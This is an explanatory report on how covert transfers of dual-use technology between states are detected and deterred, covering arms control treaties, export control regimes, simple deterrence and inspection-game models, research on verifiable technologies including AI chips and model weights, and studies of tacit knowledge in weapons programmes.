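# Detecting secret transfers of dual-use technology as a deterrent in arms control

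## What a covert transfer is and which rules forbid it

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, own or sell. A state can break such an agreement alone or with help. Suppose that states A and B sign a treaty not to make a certain weapon. State A doesn't make the weapon itself, but secretly sends the machines for making it to B or to a third state, C. An inspector who visits A finds nothing wrong, because the machines have left the country.

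A covert transfer is the secret supply of materials, equipment, expertise or information by one state, or with its knowledge, to another in breach of a rule. Much of what is supplied is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Diversion often looks similar from outside, but it is the movement of lawfully sold goods to a forbidden user or place, often by private firms and without proof that any state directed them.

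Whether anyone can detect a covert transfer depends on its footprint, meaning everything about it that an outsider could observe, such as shipments, travel, payments, communications, buildings and power use. The size of the footprint matters to arms control because a supplier that expects discovery may decide that helping is not worth the consequences.

### What moves, and who supplies it

Materials are the substances that a weapon contains or its production uses up, such as enriched uranium or the chemical ingredients of a nerve agent. Equipment includes centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), rocket engines, fermenters and computer chips. Both are physical goods, so somebody has to pack, carry and usually pay for them.

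Expertise is transferred through people. An engineer who has run a centrifuge plant can train a working team during six months abroad. Some of what the engineer teaches is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice or from a practitioner and find hard to write down. Information is what can be written down or stored in a file, such as drawings, test data and software. It can cross a border without a shipment or a traveller, and the supplier still has it afterwards.

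The supplier may be a government that has decided on the transfer, officials who act on their own, or a private firm. In practice these can be hard to tell apart. The best-known case is the network around A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a review that the US Congress ordered, reports that the network passed Pakistani nuclear weapons technology to several countries. It describes the network as "state-linked", which leaves open how much the Pakistani government ordered, knew about or overlooked. The review adds that proliferators that pool their resources can move faster, so a search for secret weapons work that looks at one country at a time can miss them.

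### Three treaties

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is available from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), dates from 1968 and is the oldest of the three main treaties. It divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states, which are all the others.

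Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or "in any way" assist a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive such weapons, make them, or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. The wording is broad enough to cover materials, equipment, advice and blueprints.

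Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover a non-nuclear-weapon state that helps another build nuclear weapons. The recipient would break Article II, but the supplier would be restricted only by Article III, paragraph 2. That paragraph forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The paragraph does not cover visiting engineers or ordinary machine tools. The treaty also does not bind states that never joined, such as Pakistan.

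Article IV, by contrast, gives all parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. There is therefore a great deal of open, lawful nuclear trade, which a secret transfer can resemble.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no two classes. Article I, which the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce reproduce in *CWC Treaty*, forbids every party to transfer chemical weapons "directly or indirectly" to anyone, or to assist anyone in any activity that the convention prohibits. It also reaches private suppliers at one remove: as OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains, each party must enforce the ban on the persons and companies within its jurisdiction. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that carries out the convention.)

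Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly bars parties from transferring biological weapons or helping anyone make or acquire them. Article IV requires each party to prevent such work on its own territory. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties.

### Supplier groups and national export controls

The treaties leave most of the detail to groups of exporting states. The NPT does not define what equipment is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, according to a United Nations conference paper (2005). In the early 1970s a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, met to agree on a definition. They kept the group informal and its decisions non-binding, and later supplier groups did the same.

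The largest nuclear export control regime is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments. It formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that states could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group keeps two lists. Its Trigger List covers goods made specially for nuclear use, and exporting any of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. Its Dual-Use List covers goods that have ordinary industrial uses but could contribute significantly to a weapons programme.

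Before 1992 the group controlled only the specialised goods. It added the second list because one NPT party with a secret weapons programme had bought uncontrolled dual-use items and used them to build the controlled ones. The group does not name the country, but the description fits Iraq. In 2004 the group asked its participants to require a licence even for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive. Participants also tell each other which dual-use exports they have refused, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply try the next.

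The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missile technology. Seven industrial countries formed it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Members are to refuse such exports in nearly all cases, and they may never export the factories that make them. Exporting governments use their own judgement on everything else, and the regime describes itself as a political understanding with no legally binding obligations.

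Only governments, acting under national law, can approve or block an export; neither group can. In the United States, the Departments of Energy and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divide this work, according to the Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The supplier group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* call on each government to set up licensing, with enforcement measures for violations, and to consider factors such as whether the buyer's country has IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 also requires every UN member to maintain such controls. A growing number do so by controlling exports, transit and trans-shipment (moving cargo from one carrier to another en route), according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence*.

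Export controls can restrain firms, but they are weak against a government that wants to make a secret transfer. That government issues the export licences itself and commands the customs officers who would otherwise inspect the shipment.

### Which rules have inspectors

Article III of the NPT requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty therefore puts inspectors in the countries that might receive forbidden help but does not require them in the five recognised nuclear powers that might give it. According to the National Academies, the inspectors' task is to verify that a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and complete. They do this with monitoring equipment and on-site inspections. Because the inspectors count only nuclear material, a set of weapon drawings in a safe would not affect their count.

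The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest verification rules on paper. The OPCW verifies that listed toxic chemicals and their ingredients are used only for permitted purposes. Any party that doubts another's compliance can also request a surprise "challenge inspection", which the other party has no right to refuse.

The biological convention has no inspectors, and *Technology Transfers Relevant to the BTWC* (2005) calls it a weak treaty by current standards for that reason. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Verification is also technically difficult. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* notes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, so inspectors could rule out few sites. In August 2026 a working group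 held its second-to-last session before the 2027 review conference, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained among the most contested points. Some states wanted easier access to biological technology for peaceful use, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse it.

The supplier groups have no inspectors either. The MTCR acknowledges that it has no regime-wide provisions for compliance or verification, and its members discuss questions bilaterally.

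### How transfers come to light

A state must consent to inspection, at least when it signs the treaty, but other means of discovery don't need its consent. The National Academies call inspection cooperative monitoring and the other means unilateral monitoring. Secret transfers mostly have to be detected by unilateral monitoring, because neither partner has declared anything to inspect.

Satellites photograph buildings, roads and railway sidings, and can detect heat with infrared sensors. Private companies now sell images that only governments once had. However, the National Academies note that outside observation does not necessarily reveal whether a missile built for both roles carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that small-scale processing of nuclear material is easier to hide.

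**Intercepted communications** are the calls, messages and radio traffic that intelligence services collect. They can tie a shipment to the person who ordered it, which a photograph almost never does. Governments seldom publish them, because doing so warns the target to change its habits.

**Human sources** are insiders such as technicians, brokers and defectors. They may know about a transfer that left no other trace, such as a drawing handed over in a hotel room. They may also lie or repeat something they misheard, and outsiders often cannot check their accounts.

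Customs and financial records include export licences, cargo manifests, insurance papers and bank transfers. They are useful in bulk, when an analyst can spot mismatches, such as when a trading company with two employees buys equipment for a large factory. Some ports also have radiation monitors, which detect radioactive material but not centrifuge parts that have never touched uranium.

**Inspectors** can take samples, read logs and ask questions on site. They mainly visit sites that a state has declared or that are already under suspicion.

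### AI chips, data centres and models

Proposals to limit AI by international agreement run into the same problem of secret help, with different goods.

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts measure the computing capacity of mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. A data centre is a building full of AI chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and this power use is part of a data centre's footprint. Hidden capacity means chips or data centres unknown to those who check compliance with an agreement.

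A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of many billions of numbers, called model weights, which start out random. In training, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict each next word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question. Each answer takes far less computing than training, but a service with millions of users still needs many chips.

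Training a large AI model is expensive, but the trained model is a file that can be small enough to carry. A model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that receives the file does not have to train the model and needs only enough chips to run it. A transfer can therefore involve equipment (chips), information (weights) or expertise (engineers who know how to keep a large training run from failing). A supplier can also keep the chips in its own country and let the recipient use them over a network, so no hardware crosses a border.

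No treaty limits any of this yet. The existing rules are national laws, most importantly the licences that the United States has required since October 2022 for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China.

### Detecting, proving, attributing and stopping

Detecting a transfer means noticing a sign that one may be under way, while proving it requires evidence that would convince a third party. In 1981 the United States believed it had detected a transfer and accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia, for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. Nobody proved that the transfer took place. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts, but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, neither reached a conclusion, and the episode showed how much depends on arriving while the forensic evidence is fresh.

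Attribution means linking the transfer to a government's decision. A customs officer can seize the goods and the invoice and detain the courier, and still not know whether a ministry ordered the transfer.

Stopping a transfer requires only speed, not proof or attribution. Interdiction means stopping or seizing goods on their way to a forbidden user. Detection is timely if it comes early enough to stop the transfer or deny the recipient its benefit. How early that is depends on the object, since a navy can turn back a ship weeks after it sails, but a copied file can no longer be recalled after a few minutes.

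The difference between a firm and a government matters most in attribution, and it limits what can be learned from smuggling cases. Court records about diversion are plentiful, partly because prosecutors can try a trader but not a foreign state. These records are good evidence that controlled goods get through and of how investigators trace them, but weaker evidence about cooperation between governments. A trader wants a profit, and his own government may know nothing of the sale or may be the one that arrests him. He has to use commercial freight and banks, which keep records, whereas a government can use military aircraft and its own couriers. So even if firms are often caught, states might not be.

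The comparison can also be wrong in the other direction, because a large volume of smuggled goods does not establish that states are willing to cheat together. A government has allies, treaties and a reputation to lose, and may refuse a deal that a trader would accept for a modest commission. The evidence is stronger in cases where investigators find that officials ordered the shipment, or knew of it and let it pass.

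## Models of when the risk of detection deters

A government that considers a covert transfer has to guess what will happen if others find out. Suppose that it gains G if the transfer stays secret and loses L if other states detect the transfer and punish it. Let P be the probability that they detect it, and r the probability that they respond with punishment once they have. Punishment then follows with probability P × r, and the government can expect

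(1 − P × r) × G − P × r × L.

If the government cares only about this sum, it will go ahead when the sum is positive. Rearranging the terms shows that the risk deters when

P × r > G / (G + L).

A 20% chance of punishment is enough to deter if the loss is four times the gain, but the chance must exceed 50% if the loss only equals the gain. Because P and r are multiplied, doubling the chance of detecting transfers adds as much deterrence as doubling the chance of acting on what is found, and better satellites add none if r is zero.

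### Counting the steps

A transfer usually takes several steps, from the first order to the installation of the parts. Suppose that there are n of them, and that outsiders notice each one with probability q, independently of the others. All n steps escape notice with probability (1 − q)^n, so

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The table sets q at 0.05, which means that outsiders miss 19 steps out of 20.

| Steps | Chance of detection, P | Loss needed to deter if punishment is certain | Chance of response needed if L = 4G |
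|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | more than 19G | no chance is high enough |
| 5 | 0.23 | more than 3.4G | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.64 | more than 0.56G | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.87 | more than 0.15G | 0.23 |

If a transfer takes 40 steps, even poor observers will probably notice at least one, and a fairly mild penalty is enough to deter it, whereas for a one-step transfer the penalty would have to be 19 times as large as the gain. A state that ships a whole factory is therefore much easier to deter than one that hands over a file, even if observers are equally good at spotting each step. How many steps a real transfer needs depends on what the recipient already has and knows.

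### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula for P treats each step as an independent chance of discovery, but in practice steps share causes of discovery. The same freight company may handle ten shipments, and if no intelligence service is watching that company, all ten go unnoticed. Suppose that the 40 steps fall into four bundles of ten, and that outsiders notice either a whole bundle or none of it. With q still at 0.05 for each bundle, P drops from 0.87 to 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2.

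Uncertainty about the observers has a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that a foreign service is watching the supplier and notices each step with probability 0.1; otherwise, nobody is watching. Each step still has a 1 in 20 chance of being noticed overall, but over 40 steps P is only about 0.49.

Detection may also come too late. The threshold G/(G + L) applies when punishment takes away the gain, as when a navy seizes the cargo. If the goods have already arrived and the cheat keeps the gain, the risk deters only when P × r exceeds G/L. If L is four times G, the threshold rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. But if L equals G, it rises from 0.5 to 1, and if L is smaller than G, no amount of detection will deter. Late detection may also reduce r, because other states may be afraid to punish a country that has just acquired a nuclear weapon.

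A transfer also needs two willing states, and they have different stakes. Suppose the supplier stands to gain 1 and lose 4, while the recipient stands to gain 10 and lose 5. The supplier is deterred if the chance of punishment is above 20%, and the recipient if it is above 67%. At a 40% chance, only the recipient would go ahead, so the transfer doesn't happen unless the recipient pays the supplier. An advance payment of between 1 and 4 would leave both better off than no deal. Together the two states stand to gain 11 and lose 9, so some payment would work at any chance of punishment below 55%. Deterring the supplier alone is therefore enough only if the recipient can't compensate it.

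False alarms can also weaken deterrence. If observers watch 40 steps of honest trade and each step has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, an innocent exporter has a 33% chance of raising at least one alarm. If other states punished on every alarm, exporters would have less reason to stay honest. With L = 4G, the chance of punishment needed to deter a cheat would rise from 0.2 to about 0.46. Governments can avoid this by demanding more evidence before they act, but that lowers r.

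### "After Detection—What?"

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for taking r and L seriously at a time when most of the debate was about P. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gain. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

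Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes and assesses the article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more. He also doubted that sanctions would hold without military measures behind them.

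Iklé's objection to purely restorative measures fits the deterrence condition above. If a state tests a forbidden weapon and its rival responds by testing one too, the violator loses only its gain and ends up where it would have been without a treaty. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In this case L is zero and the threshold is 1, so restoration deters only if detection and response are both certain.

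Punitive measures increase L, but they also burden the states that impose them. Iklé wrote that states which want to deter violations must show that they are ready for a "double sacrifice", by which he meant higher defence spending and the risk of a sharper military competition. A potential violator can see this burden and may conclude that the other side will not accept it. This is the main reason to expect r to be well below 1 even when the evidence is good.

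Iklé was writing mostly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, where the victim of a Soviet violation would have been the United States. The victim of a covert transfer is often less clear. Roberts points out that cheating on a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. States that don't feel threatened are unlikely to join a coalition to punish the violator. Roberts adds that many US allies had come to doubt American evidence, such as that about the pharmaceutical plant the United States bombed in Sudan. He suspects that some found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in penalties.

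Critics of arms control still make this argument. NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, claims that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Roberts was less pessimistic in 2001, noting that the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures since Iklé wrote, many of them with standing bodies to handle complaints, and that governments had learned something about when sanctions work. Neither argument includes an estimate of r, which would require counting actual penalties.

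### Inspection games and covert adversaries

So far P has been a fixed number. But the inspecting state chooses how hard to look, and its choice depends on how much cheating it expects. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

In a simple version, an inspection costs the inspecting state c and always catches a violation in time, while a missed violation does it D in harm. Compared with complying, the other state gains G if it cheats and is missed, and loses L if it is caught. If the inspector never looked, the other state would cheat. If the inspector always looked, the other state would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money. In the stable outcome, the inspector looks with probability G/(G + L), just often enough to leave the other state indifferent between cheating and complying. The other state cheats with probability c/D, just often enough to make inspection worth its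 cost.

Suppose the penalty L is four times the gain G from undetected cheating, and the harm D from a missed violation is 50 times the cost c of an inspection. The inspector then checks 20% of the time and the other state cheats 2% of the time. If the penalty rises to 9G, the inspector checks only 10% of the time, but the rate of cheating stays at 2% because c and D have not changed. The heavier penalty saves the inspector money without increasing compliance. If the inspector instead publicly commits to checking slightly more often than the threshold requires, say 21% of the time when the penalty is 4G, the other state can expect to lose by cheating. This promise is hard to keep once years of inspections that find no violations make it look wasteful.

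Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which parties who distrust each other want to compute something together without revealing their private data. Protecting against a party that will do anything to cheat is possible but takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) proposed protecting instead against a "covert adversary", one that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They argue that many companies, institutions and diplomats behave like this because they can't risk the embarrassment.

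Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε. If a party's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. One of their methods works much like a random inspection. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct. With ten copies, a party that has tampered with one escapes this check one time in ten, when that copy is the one left unopened. With a second safeguard that the full method needs, ε is about 0.9. With three copies and a weaker version of that safeguard, ε is 0.5 and the method takes much less computation.

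Aumann and Lindell also distinguish between a cheat who keeps the stolen information after being caught and one who gets nothing. They compare the first case to letting a bank robber keep the money after his arrest. The same distinction applies to late and timely detection of a transfer, and timely detection deters more in both settings.

*Calling Out Cheaters*, a later paper in the same line of work, adds a certificate that an honest party can publish to convince outsiders that cheating took place. Nobody can forge the certificate to frame an innocent party. Its authors believe that the fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small ε sufficient. This is a belief about how people behave, and their mathematics does not depend on it. Still, many accusations between states have lacked evidence that, like this certificate, can convince third parties.

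The comparison between cryptographic protocols and arms control is limited because random checks at declared sites will miss a covert transfer that takes place elsewhere. In a cryptographic protocol, all the relevant messages pass between the parties, and the rules can make each one checkable.

### Monitoring that is too weak or too intrusive

States could raise P by letting inspectors in, but they often refuse. Earlier work on verification, by Downs and Rocke, Kilgour, and Wittman, assumed that monitoring would sometimes miss cheating and looked for the best design. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't agree to as much monitoring as they need. They answer that inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also show how to attack it.

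In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Arming costs k in each period and succeeds in that period with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. Let S be what the two sides save between them by having a deal, W what the arming state can expect once it has the new weapon, and V what it gets if the deal collapses. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. A deal that relies only on the watcher's own intelligence is possible when

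δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k.

The left side is the most the arming state can lose by cheating. The watcher can offer the arming state up to S for complying, and withdraws the offer if the new weapon appears or if it notices the attempt to cheat. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

In an invented example that leaves out k and δ, S is 2 and W − V is 8. If arming has a 10% chance of success per period, the watcher has to notice at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, it has to notice at least three quarters of them, and at 25% it has to notice them all. Coe and Vaynman's model contains no secret supplier, but outside help would raise λ, so monitoring that is good enough against a state working alone may not be good enough against the same state with a partner.

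If national intelligence falls short, inspections can raise τ. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest acceptable level of monitoring the transparency requirement. The highest acceptable level is the security requirement, above which the watcher learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. No deal is possible when the transparency requirement is higher than the security requirement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a level of monitoring that works, and it would never have to be perfect.

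The gap between the two limits depends on what the agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check production at a few large plants, but to check weapon-making they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is quick, is done on a small scale and is easy to pass off as testing of ordinary explosives.

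Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Iraq did this, they argue, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not replace inspections, as it had learned of hidden parts of Iraq's earlier programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

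The arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases matter, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The model also rules out false alarms, although Iraq was arguably the most expensive one in the history of arms control.

Other researchers put politics ahead of monitoring. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement is worth discussing only once both sides are open to a deal in principle, and that they do not seem to be today. Vaynman has since turned to domestic politics in a 2026 book. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

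### Which technologies states can agree to limit

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit rockets, reactors and warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of each technology to try to explain why dual-use technology blocks agreement in some cases and not in others.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether manufacturers develop them in different ways, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more information to detect a violation.

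The other property is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A cheap technology with many uses is located near many other secrets, which inspectors will also see. High integration makes inspections more dangerous to the inspected state. Combining the two properties gives four groups.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
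|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with national intelligence or limited inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone", where agreements fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

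Nuclear technology shows that arms control can be possible even when violations are hard to detect. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, so a state can open them to inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection.

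Because warships are used throughout a navy, inspecting a shipyard would reveal a great deal about the fleet. But heavy guns and armour are hard to mistake for civilian equipment, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors.

In the dead zone, states need inspections but can't tolerate them. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, without reaching an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for inspections could create an unacceptable risk. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

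To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all. They checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. They used a written codebook to grade each technology high or low on both properties, and split technologies that changed over time into periods, which gave 29 episodes. They then examined whether states had reached an agreement, what monitoring it included, and whether the negotiators had worried about detection or disclosure. They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five, and count none against it.

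That score somewhat overstates the support for the theory. The grades are judgements by researchers who already knew the outcomes, and who decided which of the four signs of distinguishability mattered most when the signs conflicted. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of them, motor vehicles, counts as strong support although the data set lists no attempt at an agreement. The method also assumes other causes are constant, so it can't show how much technology matters compared with politics.

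The case histories are more convincing than the total. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 because the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, which used the same rockets and pads, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreement. Satellite cameras had also improved, but a 1971 US intelligence estimate attributed the improved intelligence to the differences between missiles and space rockets. The 1979 comparison is even more convincing. That June the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck, so bad relations alone can't explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

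Vaynman and Volpe studied whether states reach agreements and did not measure how often secret transfers are detected. But the two properties of technology they examined can affect q, the chance that an outsider notices a given step. If military and civilian goods look alike, a customs officer can open a crate and still miss the violation. If the goods also have many civilian uses, a smuggler can hide the crate among many lawful shipments.

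Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about controlling artificial intelligence. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code, and they expect armed forces and businesses to use AI almost everywhere. States would then refuse to open their systems to inspection for fear of exposing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" and suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

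This is a forecast from the theory, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies in the data. AI chips are not in the data either, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They say that including components would have strengthened their results, because no international agreement limits them, but they concede that states had little to gain from such limits. Their argument also applies mainly to rules that permit civilian AI and forbid military AI. If an agreement instead capped the total number of chips in a country, inspectors would not have to know what each chip was for, and a secret shipment would break the rule however the recipient used it. But such a cap would also restrict civilian uses, which states have usually been unwilling to accept.

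## Experiments and studies on what a recipient needs

Handing over a drawing or a file takes a single step, which makes it the hardest kind of transfer to deter. How much that matters depends on whether the recipient needs only written information or also needs machines, materials and experienced people.

### A bomb design from the open literature

By the early 1960s, American analysts were worrying about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of additional states would acquire nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed such weapons, set out to learn how far a small state could get toward building them without access to secrets. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the test ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a publisher of declassified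 government documents, has released redacted versions of the official reports.

The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists had to produce a credible weapon design from published literature alone, though they could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. A committee monitored them but communicated with them only in writing, because a member's facial expression could have given away the answer.

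The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. After the final briefing, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A State Department notice also called the design workable. The government still withholds the detailed conclusions, so outsiders can't check what doubts the assessors had.

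Someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank didn't think so. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment also left out most of the work of getting a bomb. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. They built nothing, their "test" was hypothetical and, most importantly, they did not have to produce any nuclear material. An appendix to their report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. By comparison, the design work took only three person-years. A state that secretly receives a design may save some time, but it still has to build the part of the programme that satellites and inspectors are most likely to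 see.

### Knowledge that stays with people

A recipient that has the material and a design on paper may still be unable to build a nuclear weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial. They argue that if all designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later state would have to reinvent them more than copy them.

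The two sociologists gave an example in The Independent. During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* collects cases in which countries or laboratories had the documents and still struggled. The Soviet Union had papers from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and needed four years to build its bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it also had trouble reproducing the weapon. If press reports are right, Pakistan received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs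 from China, but Dennis sees little effect on the speed of Pakistan's program.

His most telling case is the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952 and later ran the Nth Country Experiment. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests fizzled, and one explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device.

None of these cases isolates the effect of skill. The Soviet Union spent its four years building a whole nuclear industry, which it would have needed however well its designers understood the papers. The Livermore designers failed partly because they insisted on new materials and techniques. But the cases do show that having the documents is a poor guide to when a state will have a weapon. They don't contradict the Nth Country Experiment, since nobody ever tried to build its design. Frank himself said that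 blueprints could convey basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme without stopping it. American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and at the height of the Cold War they had only about 50 people at that level. But the need for personal skill can decrease over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Today laboratories buy a machine and train staff to use it.

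Biological weapons programmes have run into similar trouble. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) attributes this to intangible factors, such as how a programme organises and manages its scientists. She finds that these factors constrained small programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, in the same way as large ones. They hinder covert programmes most, because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. For example, teams kept apart to prevent leaks cannot learn from each other's mistakes. A state that hides its work therefore benefits less from the help it receives.

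### Centrifuges with and without help

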